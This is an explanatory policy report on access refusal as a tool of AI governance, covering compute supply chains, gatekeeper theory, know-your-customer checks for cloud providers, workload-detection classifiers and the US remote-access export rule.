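# Refusing access to cloud computing and AI models as a tool of AI governance

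## What is access refusal, and who can do it?

On 25 September 2025, Microsoft announced that it had cut off certain Israeli military subscriptions from cloud storage and artificial intelligence (AI) services. According to Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025), the company acted after reviewing press reports that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, used Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and process intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

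Access refusal is a provider's decision not to serve a customer, to limit what the customer can use, or to end an existing service. When Microsoft ended a service, it presented the decision as its own. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers.

In other cases a government requires the refusal. Export controls are laws that require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology to certain places or users. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls for goods with both civilian and military uses. Its remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, extends them to computing power that companies from China and certain other countries rent in foreign data centres, as The National Law Review's *BIS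 Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

A restricted customer is a person or organisation that a provider may not serve, or may serve only within limits, under the law or the provider's own policy. A chokepoint is a point in a supply chain that most users must pass through and few firms or states control, so a refusal there is hard to get around.

Governments already rely on airlines to check passengers' identities and deny boarding, and on banks to keep records and block illicit payments. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose a similar role for firms that supply computing power. Most advanced AI development takes place inside private companies, and authorities often have only the companies' own reports to go on. A firm that rents out computing power has an independent view of its customers and can cut off their access.

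### The supply chain from chip to user

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer passes large amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference. Training and inference both need computing power, and for the most advanced models both happen in data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips. These data centres are so expensive that many developers rent computing power instead of building their own.

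Refusing someone computing power can stop them from training a new model or running an existing one for many users. It is less effective against someone who needs to run only one copy of a finished model, because that takes far less computing power than training it.

The chip seller is first in the supply chain and can refuse access by declining to ship. Nvidia dominates this market, and firms such as Dell and Supermicro build its chips into servers. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report that sellers now refuse to supply "neoclouds", cloud firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, if any of the capacity goes to Chinese companies. A chip seller can thus shut out companies it never deals with directly. It has less control once the chips are delivered. Engineers have proposed chips that stop working without periodic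 authorisation, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical.

The data centre operator is the next party that can refuse access. It runs the building and its power supply and often owns the chips. It can deny space or capacity, even long after the chip seller has been paid. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the new rule places duties on these operators, including those outside the United States, as well as on hardware suppliers.

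The cloud provider rents out computing power over the internet, often from data centres it operates itself. It has the widest choice of measures. It can suspend an account, reduce the number of chips a customer may use, or refuse to run a particular model. Providers routinely take such measures for unpaid bills, abuse and legal reasons.

A reseller buys access from a provider and sells it to its own customers. It can refuse them access, and it may be the only firm that knows who they are. Those customers can also lose service if the provider cuts off the reseller. Railway, a company with more than three million users, runs other firms' software and depends partly on Google's cloud. Google suspended its account on 19 May 2026 during an automated sweep against abuse such as cryptocurrency mining. TechRadar's *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (2026) reports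 that Google restored the account within nine minutes, but full service took about eight hours to return. Even work that Railway ran on other companies' clouds failed, because the system directing its network traffic was hosted by Google.

The model developer trains the model and chooses how to release it. A hosted model stays on the seller's or a cloud provider's computers, and customers use it over the internet. Every request passes through those computers, so the company that controls them can refuse any request. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic disabled its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers in response to a US government order concerning foreign nationals (Ayub, 2026, *Anthropic's shock suspension of new AI tools is a wake-up call*).

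An open-weight model is one whose weights users can download and run on their own machines. The developer cannot switch off copies that users have already downloaded, though it can withhold the next version from them.

Two kinds of model distributor (a firm that gives others access to AI models) act as intermediaries between developers and users. A cloud marketplace offers models from several developers through one account, and can remove a model from its catalogue or bar a customer from using it. If the developer also sells directly, the customer may buy from the developer instead, so a refusal is effective only if both firms take part. A site that hosts model files, such as Hugging Face, can delete files or require users to get approval before downloading them. It cannot control copies that users have already downloaded. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that weights can be copied rapidly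 and that outsiders cannot readily confirm a deletion.

### When should a third party have to refuse?

All of these firms can refuse access, but whether the law should require them to is an older question. In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they could have prevented but neither committed nor chiefly profited from. He had in mind accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He used "gatekeeper liability" to mean liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation.

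Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four criteria by which Kraakman judged whether such a duty makes sense:

- the misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter it;
- private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or inadequate;
- gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever else the market offers;
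- legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties. Railway's users bore costs of just this kind.

The case for a legal duty on providers of rented computing power is easiest to make on the first two criteria. A US agency has little direct power over a developer in Beijing, but it can penalise a data centre operator that wants more American chips. The operator earns rent from the developer and has no commercial reason to turn it away. Reliability is harder to establish because it depends on what other suppliers will do.

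The theory also fits the remote-access rule less well because Kraakman wrote about misconduct. Microsoft's decision concerned what a customer was allegedly doing, but the rule applies to a company because of where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Chinese firm that rents chips to train a translation model may have harmed nobody. The argument for refusing it has to rest on what China might gain from the computing power, and Kraakman's criteria do not settle whether that is a good enough reason.

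His account of the roles a gatekeeper can play is easier to apply here. A bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test, such as where a company is headquartered, which is simple at least on paper. A chaperone monitors what a client does over a continuing relationship, which is closer to what a cloud provider would need to do if a ban covered certain uses. A chaperone needs to know much more than a bouncer and usually has to intrude more. A whistleblower reports to the authorities and doesn't have to refuse anyone.

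Zittrain wrote about the internet, where regulators had long relied on the firms that carry or host other people's material. Peer-to-peer file sharing weakened that approach because it often left no central service for a court to shut down. Some writers now see the same problem with AI. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises an argument by Alexander that capable open-weight models make control through computing power partly obsolete, because users no longer have to go through a small number of cloud providers to reach them.

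### Cutting off and watching

Kraakman's framework takes the gatekeeper's position as given. *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019), explains how such positions arise and how states use them. Global networks for money and information tend to grow around a few hubs, because a service with many members is more useful to each new one and large operators are cheaper to use. Once everybody has joined, it is hard for any one member to leave. The founders of SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions, wanted efficiency and were not thinking of sanctions. By 2016 it had reached some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

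A state with authority over a hub can gain two powers, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect and the panopticon effect. The chokepoint effect is the power to limit or penalise others' use of the hub. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe everyone, is the power to gather information from what passes through the hub. A state may have one power without the other. It needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and domestic institutions able to give the orders each power requires. According to Farrell and Newman, the United States could obtain information from internet companies but lacked the institutions to make them cut other states off.

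The same division between monitoring customers and cutting them off appears in the proposals for cloud providers. Heim and colleagues propose that providers keep records, verify what customers do, and in some cases restrict access. Restricting access can undermine monitoring, because a provider that refuses a customer stops seeing what that customer does. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that severe restriction without a supervised alternative is likely to push demand towards providers outside Western regulation, whereas monitored cloud access would keep more of the activity open to audit.

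The hub theory may only partly describe AI. Farrell and Newman exclude from it commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure. Rented computing power is somewhat like these commodities, because a customer gains little from other customers using the same cloud and can move its work elsewhere if it finds enough chips. The market is concentrated because data centres are expensive and chips are hard to make. This suggests that the supply of advanced chips is the tightest chokepoint, and that a refusal by any single cloud provider is easier to escape.

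### Five conditions for refusal to work

Kraakman's criteria and Farrell and Newman's account of hubs, together with the difference between hosted and downloaded models, yield five conditions. Access refusal is likely to achieve its purpose to the extent that:

1. the customer needs the service;
2. the customer has few substitutes;
3. the provider can identify the customer;
4. the provider can cut the customer off later;
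5. the provider has reason to comply.

The conditions on need and substitutes come from the idea of a hub that is hard to do without and hard to bypass. The identification condition follows from Kraakman's concern with the cost of detection. Providers need to be able to cut off access later because customers change their owners, purposes and clients after the first sale. A provider's reason to comply can come from private incentives or from a state's power to give orders that firms will obey.

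Chinese AI companies appear to need overseas computing power. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said after the November 2026 rule that the training schedule for the company's next models would probably suffer, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. The same report cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that overseas data centres could supply roughly a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

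How long substitutes take to develop matters as well as how many exist. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic alternatives, according to the Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026). The Chinese developer DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model on Huawei chips, though Huawei's planned products still trail Nvidia's best. Refusal encourages investment in such substitutes. Farrell and Newman give an earlier example, Germany's attempt to develop wireless communication in response to British control of undersea telegraph cables.

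Customers may find a substitute for simpler services almost at once. According to the Guardian's sources, cited in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, Unit 8200 moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first press report, weeks before Microsoft announced its decision. The sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon commented. Storage for intercepted calls is evidently easier to replace than a cluster of chips large enough to train an advanced model.

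Identifying customers is already getting harder. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that, according to industry insiders, Chinese companies are exploring access to American and European data centres through local entities without obvious ties to China. The insiders also called this risky and doubted that it would provide enough computing power, so a company that can hide its identity when placing a small order may not be able to do so for a large one.

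Chip sellers have gone beyond what the rule demands. It requires a licence only above a set amount of computing power, but sellers reportedly reject cloud firms that rent any capacity to Chinese clients. Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* reports that Nvidia previously set the limit at 50 per cent of a cloud firm's chips. As a result of the stricter policy, sellers are looking for new buyers for thousands of processors, and rents for the B300, a recent Nvidia chip, have fallen by about 7 per cent in a month. Sellers that accept such losses presumably fear the penalty for a mistake more than they value the business, and some customers they could legally serve will go without.

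## How can a cloud provider tell whom to refuse?

A cloud provider first sees a new customer as an account with a name, a payment method and an order for chips. To enforce a ban on certain companies, the provider has to find out which company is behind the account, who owns that company and whether a government has listed the company or any of its owners. To enforce limits on how much computing power a customer may use, or what the customer may use it for, the provider also has to monitor the account after service begins.

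Cloud providers can use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to decide whom to refuse, both before and during service. Banks developed these checks to identify clients and detect money laundering. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require firms that rent out computing power to carry them out. The checks would apply only above a threshold of computing use, which they suggested initially setting near the amount used to train leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.

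The following year, Heim and colleagues set out four roles for providers:

- As securer, the provider protects customers' models and data from theft, with guards, access controls and network defences.
- As record keeper, it keeps information about customers and the computing power they use, so that investigators can later trace an incident to a company.
- As verifier, it checks who customers are and whether their activity matches what they have declared.
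- As enforcer, it limits or ends access.

Security matters for refusal because someone who steals a finished model can use it without permission. Heim and colleagues think good ordinary security practice protects against most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not against state-backed hacking groups. The other three roles follow the order in which a provider would deal with a customer.

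### Identifying the customer

Under Egan and Heim's proposal, the provider would ask the customer for its name, proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, and the names of its directors, board members and senior managers. For key staff and owners, it would also record nationality, date and place of birth, home address and the number of an official identity document. It would check the answers against government registries. The customer would explain in general terms what it wanted the computing power for, and the provider would look into anyone the customer planned to sublet it to.

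Providers already hold some of this information. They collect names and bank details for billing, and their systems log each user's internet address, time zone and device language. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of it, and AI may make convincing false documents easier to produce. For the largest customers, they suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banking, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company and its owners.

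Providers can more easily judge customers who place large orders. A customer that wants thousands of connected chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team, and Egan and Heim note that providers may already investigate such customers to make sure they can pay. A small order placed online gets much less attention.

The company that signs the contract may not be the one that uses the chips. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists questions a compliance team now has to answer, including who ultimately benefits from the computing and whether an intermediary is training models for a restricted company. A provider that sells through a reseller can answer them only if the reseller has questioned its own customers.

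Chip sellers face the same problem with the customers of the data centres they supply. It arose, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), because Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but appeared able to rent them in data centres elsewhere, and chip imports into Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand surged. Under the remote-access rule, a seller has to consider the data centre's customers as well as the data centre itself. BIS expects the seller to keep records of the data centre's checks, according to the article. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, the seller must resolve the matter before shipping the chips.

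### Tracing owners and checking lists

A cloud provider first checks the names of the customer, its managers and its owners against official lists, such as the US Treasury's list of sanctioned persons and the BIS Entity List, which covers organisations that need a licence to receive certain US goods. A listed company can get past this check by ordering through an unlisted subsidiary, so the provider also has to trace who owns the customer.

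Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner as a person who exercises substantial control over a company, or who owns or controls at least 25 per cent of it. They hoped that a reporting requirement due to begin in January 2024 would make it easier to find out who is behind shell companies. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the requirement is now much less helpful for identifying the owners of American shell companies.

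The result of an ownership check can depend on how ownership is calculated. Suppose a restricted firm owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 60 per cent of the customer. Unrelated investors own the rest of both companies.

- Multiplying the stakes gives 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. The restricted firm has an indirect stake of 36 per cent in the customer, which is below half.
- Testing each link against 50 per cent gives a different answer. The restricted firm owns more than half of the holding company, so the holding company counts as restricted. The holding company owns more than half of the customer, so the customer counts as restricted too.

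Multiplying the ownership stakes gives the restricted firm's share of the customer's value. The link-by-link test better indicates who controls the customer, since a majority owner can usually outvote everyone else at each level.

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers most American financial sanctions, tests each link in a chain of ownership. A company meets the test if sanctioned owners together hold 50 per cent or more of it. BIS adopted a similar test in September 2025 for companies owned by firms on the Entity List and certain other lists, then suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, so a provider has to check whether the test is in force on the date of the order. The European Union's asset freezes also use a 50 per cent ownership test, along with a separate test of control that a majority owner at each level would normally meet.

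The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, due to apply from July 2027, multiplies ownership stakes to find the individuals who own 25 per cent or more of a company. A person with the same stakes as the restricted firm would hold 36 per cent and count as a beneficial owner.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the main test in the remote-access rule is where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The test uses no percentage. If the restricted firm in the example were a Chinese company at the top of its group, the rule would probably cover the customer even if the customer had offices and staff in Singapore. A provider that checked only the 36 per cent figure would miss this customer.

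Some warning signs do not depend on a customer's name or who owns it. Egan and Heim suggest that providers consider unclear sources of funding, large flows of data to or from a country of concern, directors affiliated with research institutions there, and requests for far more computing power than today's leading models need. Each of these is a reason to ask questions, but a customer that shows one might still be entirely lawful to serve, such as an American start-up with a director who also holds a post at a Chinese university.

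### Measuring use without reading it

Cloud providers promise customers that they will not inspect their code or data, except where the law compels them or the service cannot run otherwise. They still see a good deal from outside. Heim and colleagues sorted the available information by what it shows and how easily a customer could falsify it:

| Information | What it helps to establish | Can the customer falsify it? |
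|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Often |
| Chips ordered and hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Very hard or impossible |
| Power use and traffic between machines | The amount and type of work | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of each chip's processors and memory | The amount and type of work, in more detail | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
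| Code, data and training settings | Exactly what the customer is running | Providers do not normally see it |

The billing records alone support a useful estimate. The amount of computing is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each chip, times utilisation (the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach), times the length of use. For 750 Nvidia H100 chips over 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation:

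750 × 989 trillion operations per second × 0.40 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The customer in the example could therefore perform about a ninth as many.

The calculation assumes that all 750 chips work on one task for the full 90 days, and that the customer has no chips elsewhere. The speed is Nvidia's figure for the fastest standard version of the H100, using 16-bit numbers without the shortcuts that skip zeros in the data. Heim and colleagues say that about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation would perform 10^26 operations, which implies a peak speed of only about 630 trillion operations per second per chip. At that speed, the 750 chips would perform about 1.5 × 10^24 operations.

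Utilisation is the least certain input, because a bill does not show it. The provider can assume 100 per cent, which gives a ceiling of 5.8 × 10^24 operations, or measure how busy the chips are. Even an exact total may overstate the final model's size. Egan and Heim point out that developers repeat and refine their work, so total use can be two to four times what the final training run needs.

Under one proposal, providers would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of a threshold for total operations, complete identity checks before the customer reaches the threshold, and end access if the customer reaches it unchecked. With the threshold at Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, a customer with 750 H100 chips would set off the first warning after about 410 days and reach the threshold after about 820. A limit on total operations is therefore slow to catch a customer who rents a moderate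 number of chips for a long time. The remote-access rule is based on the computing power that a data centre makes available, and 750 H100s are just under its limit on the first day.

### Telling training from other work

Some rules and contracts depend on what the customer does with the chips. A government may want to know about the training of large models but not about inference, and a provider may want to check a customer's claim that it only runs finished models.

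When a model answers a request (inference), data passes through it in one direction, called the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and then a step that updates the weights. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, explain that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

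Large training runs also use computing power in a recognisable way. Heim and colleagues expected them to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic to the outside internet. All six commercial providers they interviewed said that companies often already collected this kind of data to improve their services.

Earlier classifiers (programs that sort work into categories) had reached about 95 per cent accuracy at recognising different types of AI model from such data. Heim and colleagues doubted that classifiers would be as accurate in a working cloud, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few hardware set-ups. They also thought a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

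Rahman and Tajdari tested a wider range of hardware. They made 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, in machines ranging from a laptop to data centre servers with eight chips. The runs covered AI training, inference and other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second they recorded nine readings that the chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It caught 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work as training.

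That false-alarm rate matters more when training is rare. If a provider checked 10,000 jobs, of which 100 were training, the same error rates would give about 99 correct alarms and 303 false ones. Three of every four flagged customers would not have been training a model. The provider can require more confidence before raising an alarm, which protects innocent customers but lets more training through.

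A customer may also disguise its work. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari did so two months later, inventing disguises and then retraining a classifier to recognise them, over five rounds. The classifier was noticeably worse at detecting some disguises it had not been trained on, especially those designed with knowledge of how it worked. It did much better when the customer's training run was spread over several chips, which is the more important case for large models, but the tests went up to only eight chips, far fewer than the thousands in a large cluster.

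These results also depend on nobody tampering with the readings. A cloud provider can usually trust readings from its own machines, because customers who rent the chips do not control the machines, but a government checking the provider cannot, because the provider could alter the readings or replay old ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured power use without relying on the chip's own software. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The weight update was the easiest part of training to recognise.

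They also recorded disguised training. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, which would be expensive for a developer that pays by the hour. The improved classifier caught nearly all the training disguised by three of the four methods. The fourth was harder to detect until they added a rule aimed at the weight update. The test used a single chip, and an inspector would need physical access to the data centre and probably a continuous presence there.

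Neither test shows what a model is for. A provider can use a classifier to detect that a customer is training a model, but a translation model and a model for finding software weaknesses may look much alike from outside. Harmful use of a finished model is even harder to detect. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether such use would take enough computing power to stand out from ordinary customers' work.

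Confidential computing may eventually help. It keeps code and data in a protected area of the chip that the provider cannot read, and the chip can issue proof of specific facts, such as that the customer ran a required safety test. Heim and colleagues said in 2024 that developers had yet to validate these uses fully in working data centres. Without such proofs, confidential computing only reduces what the provider can see.

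### Acting on the result

A provider's response should be proportionate to the strength of its evidence. A confirmed match with a sanctions list can justify refusing an order at once. An alarm from a classifier is a reason to ask the customer for an explanation, since most such alarms may be false. Heim and colleagues sketch a procedure in which the provider first asks the customer to state its intended use, then compares the statement with the measurements, and investigates further when the classifier's result is inconclusive.

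The provider can slow the customer's access while it investigates, or stop only the suspect task. Suspending the whole account can harm many other people, as in the Railway case. Blocking a particular model on rented chips is much harder than blocking an account, because the provider would have to know what the customer's code contains.

Deciding whether to report a customer to the government is separate from deciding whether to refuse them. A provider may have to report a customer it continues to serve, or may refuse one without telling anybody. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers pass on information only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, and keep the rest in their own records. Egan and Heim suggest that providers record the access they grant and the access they deny, so that investigators can check their decisions later.

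Those checks matter most where the provider owns the AI developer or has invested in it, because it then has a further motive to ignore problems. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to be able to halt the largest training runs. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, they propose checking customers before granting access, then conducting audits and reviewing computing logs afterwards. Egan and Heim add rewards for whistleblowers and fines. They point out that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until a large penalty in 1985.

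A careful provider can still miss a customer that splits its computing among several providers, each of which sees only a small order. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) judged that work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with this.

### Privacy and cost

Customer checks collect personal information, which critics say conflicts with privacy law. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, for the view that KYC for cloud providers is incompatible with other rules of this kind. The paper also casts doubt on whether monitoring the content of customers' work at the necessary scale would be legally or commercially workable, even with privacy-protecting techniques.

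Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme concerns a few companies with very large workloads. European data protection law mainly protects individuals and places fewer limits on information about companies, and the provider can estimate computing use without opening a customer's files. These points answer the objection to measuring use better than the objection to identity checks, because directors and owners are individuals, and their home addresses and birth dates are personal data. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that detailed readings from the chips may also expose something about the customer's data.

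Sending the information abroad is also difficult, because the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States for not protecting Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues suggest that an American provider could report a customer in an allied country to that country's own government, which would then share some information with the US government. This would need an agreement with each ally.

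Critics can point to the cost of compliance in banking, where US financial institutions spent an estimated 40.7 billion dollars on financial-crime compliance in 2022. Egan and Heim answer that their threshold would catch only a handful of customers. By one estimate, training GPT-4 cost 50 million dollars, and a company with that budget can afford the paperwork. The providers would be firms such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which already have large legal departments.

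The reply holds only if the scheme is narrow. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify all their foreign customers, and critics objected that this would harm privacy and make American providers less competitive. Heim and colleagues limited their argument to the largest users. They also recognised that new duties can keep smaller providers out of the market, and suggested shared standards and open-source tools to lower the cost of complying.

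The remote-access rule affects smaller providers than Egan and Heim intended. A data centre with a few thousand advanced chips may never host a training run on the scale of GPT-4, but its supplier will now want to know who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. A small operator has to do much of the same work as Microsoft, with far fewer customers to spread the cost over.

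## What must cloud providers refuse by law?

The remote-access rule closes much of the loophole that let Chinese companies rent advanced AI chips abroad when they could not lawfully buy them. A foreign data centre now needs a BIS licence to give companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power on chips subject to US export controls. Without a licence, it must refuse the customer or keep the customer's use within the limit.

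### How renting escaped the controls

In January 2009, BIS advised that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS repeated this position in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On this view, a Chinese company that rented a server in Singapore received only the results of its calculations.

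The advice became much more important once the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened those limits from 17 November 2023. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world "to or for" a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) described this as a way to stop such companies from obtaining chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches. Renting chips from an unrelated data centre still appeared lawful, so chip imports to Malaysia, Singapore and their neighbours surged.

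In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed rules for American cloud providers. According to Ankura's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* (2024), providers and their foreign resellers would have had to identify foreign customers and report any that could be training a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. American providers would also have been responsible for their resellers' checks and, where necessary, would have had to stop dealing with resellers that failed to carry them out.

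According to Mondaq's *Cloud Services Compliance* (2024), the proposal rested on a 2021 presidential order that authorised the identity checks and a 2023 order that called for the reports on training. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule. The 2021 order survived, so Commerce could still finalise the identity checks, but they don't bind cloud providers while they are only proposed.

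The Biden administration's next attempt, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was much broader. Usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, it revised the chip controls and added a control on the weights of certain closed models. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and capped how many most countries could receive. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) gives the cap as 790 million TPP (total processing performance) per country from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. A government that promised to protect the chips could have received up to twice as many.

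In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It instead issued guidance telling exporters to look closely at data centres that use more than 10 megawatts. It also warned that exporters might need a licence if they knew a foreign cloud provider would train models for a Chinese company for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance contained no general ban on commercial rental.

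The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first made checks on remote users a condition of certain chip sales in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to sell certain chips to China. The Federal Register notice lists the Nvidia H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips. Among other things, the exporter has to certify that American customers have enough supply, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips. Pillsbury adds that shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the amount sold for use in the United States, and that the recipient needs know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

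The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, and BIS supported it, but WilmerHale reported on 18 November 2026 that it had not become law. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### When a data centre needs a licence

BIS issued the remote-access rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The agency's announcement credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it.

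The main provision is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. It requires a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or servers that contain them, or to transfer them within a foreign country, when the sender knows they are going to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The rule covers data centres in allied countries and foreign data centres run by American companies.

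A chip's TPP depends on its peak speed and on the length of the numbers it works with. The H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758, so 758 H100s exceed the limit. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* makes similar calculations for other hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
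|---|---:|---:|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 Nvidia B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The limit applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use, however large the data centre is. An operator with 100,000 H100s could still rent 700 of them to a Chinese company. It would take more than two years to match the computation used to train GPT-4 with that many chips. A restricted company can therefore run finished models or train smaller ones within the limit, but it cannot train a frontier model in a reasonable time using one such data centre.

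Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several connected buildings. BIS adds together the access a customer has at "linked data centres", which work as one system, sharing resources, balancing work and copying data across a network. If five linked sites each give a Chinese company access to 200 H100s, the total is 15.8 million TPP and the access needs a licence.

It is less clear whether a data centre operator must add together the use of several unrelated Chinese companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds no definite answer. Two customers with 400 H100s each would be below the limit individually, at 6.3 million TPP, but above it combined, at 12.7 million. The provision refers to access for "companies" in the plural, so a cautious operator would add them up.

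The rule's headquarters test applies to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. Law firms disagree on how many countries the list contains. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) counts 24, while Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22. All include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but a provider with a customer from a less prominent country needs to check the current list in the regulations.

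The rule can also cover a data centre whose customer is from an unrestricted country. BIS explains in the preamble that access "for" a restricted company includes access for someone who trains or helps to train models for that company, or provides models to it. Suppose a Singaporean AI developer rents 1,000 H100s in Japan and uses them to serve a model to a company in Shanghai. The data centre may need a licence if it knows about the arrangement, even though it has no Chinese customers.

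BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, services or content. An online shop's recommendation system can qualify if the shop uses the computing power for nothing else and the system does not generate text, images, software or other new content. The party relying on the exception must report the restricted company's name, the amount of computing power and the checks it made.

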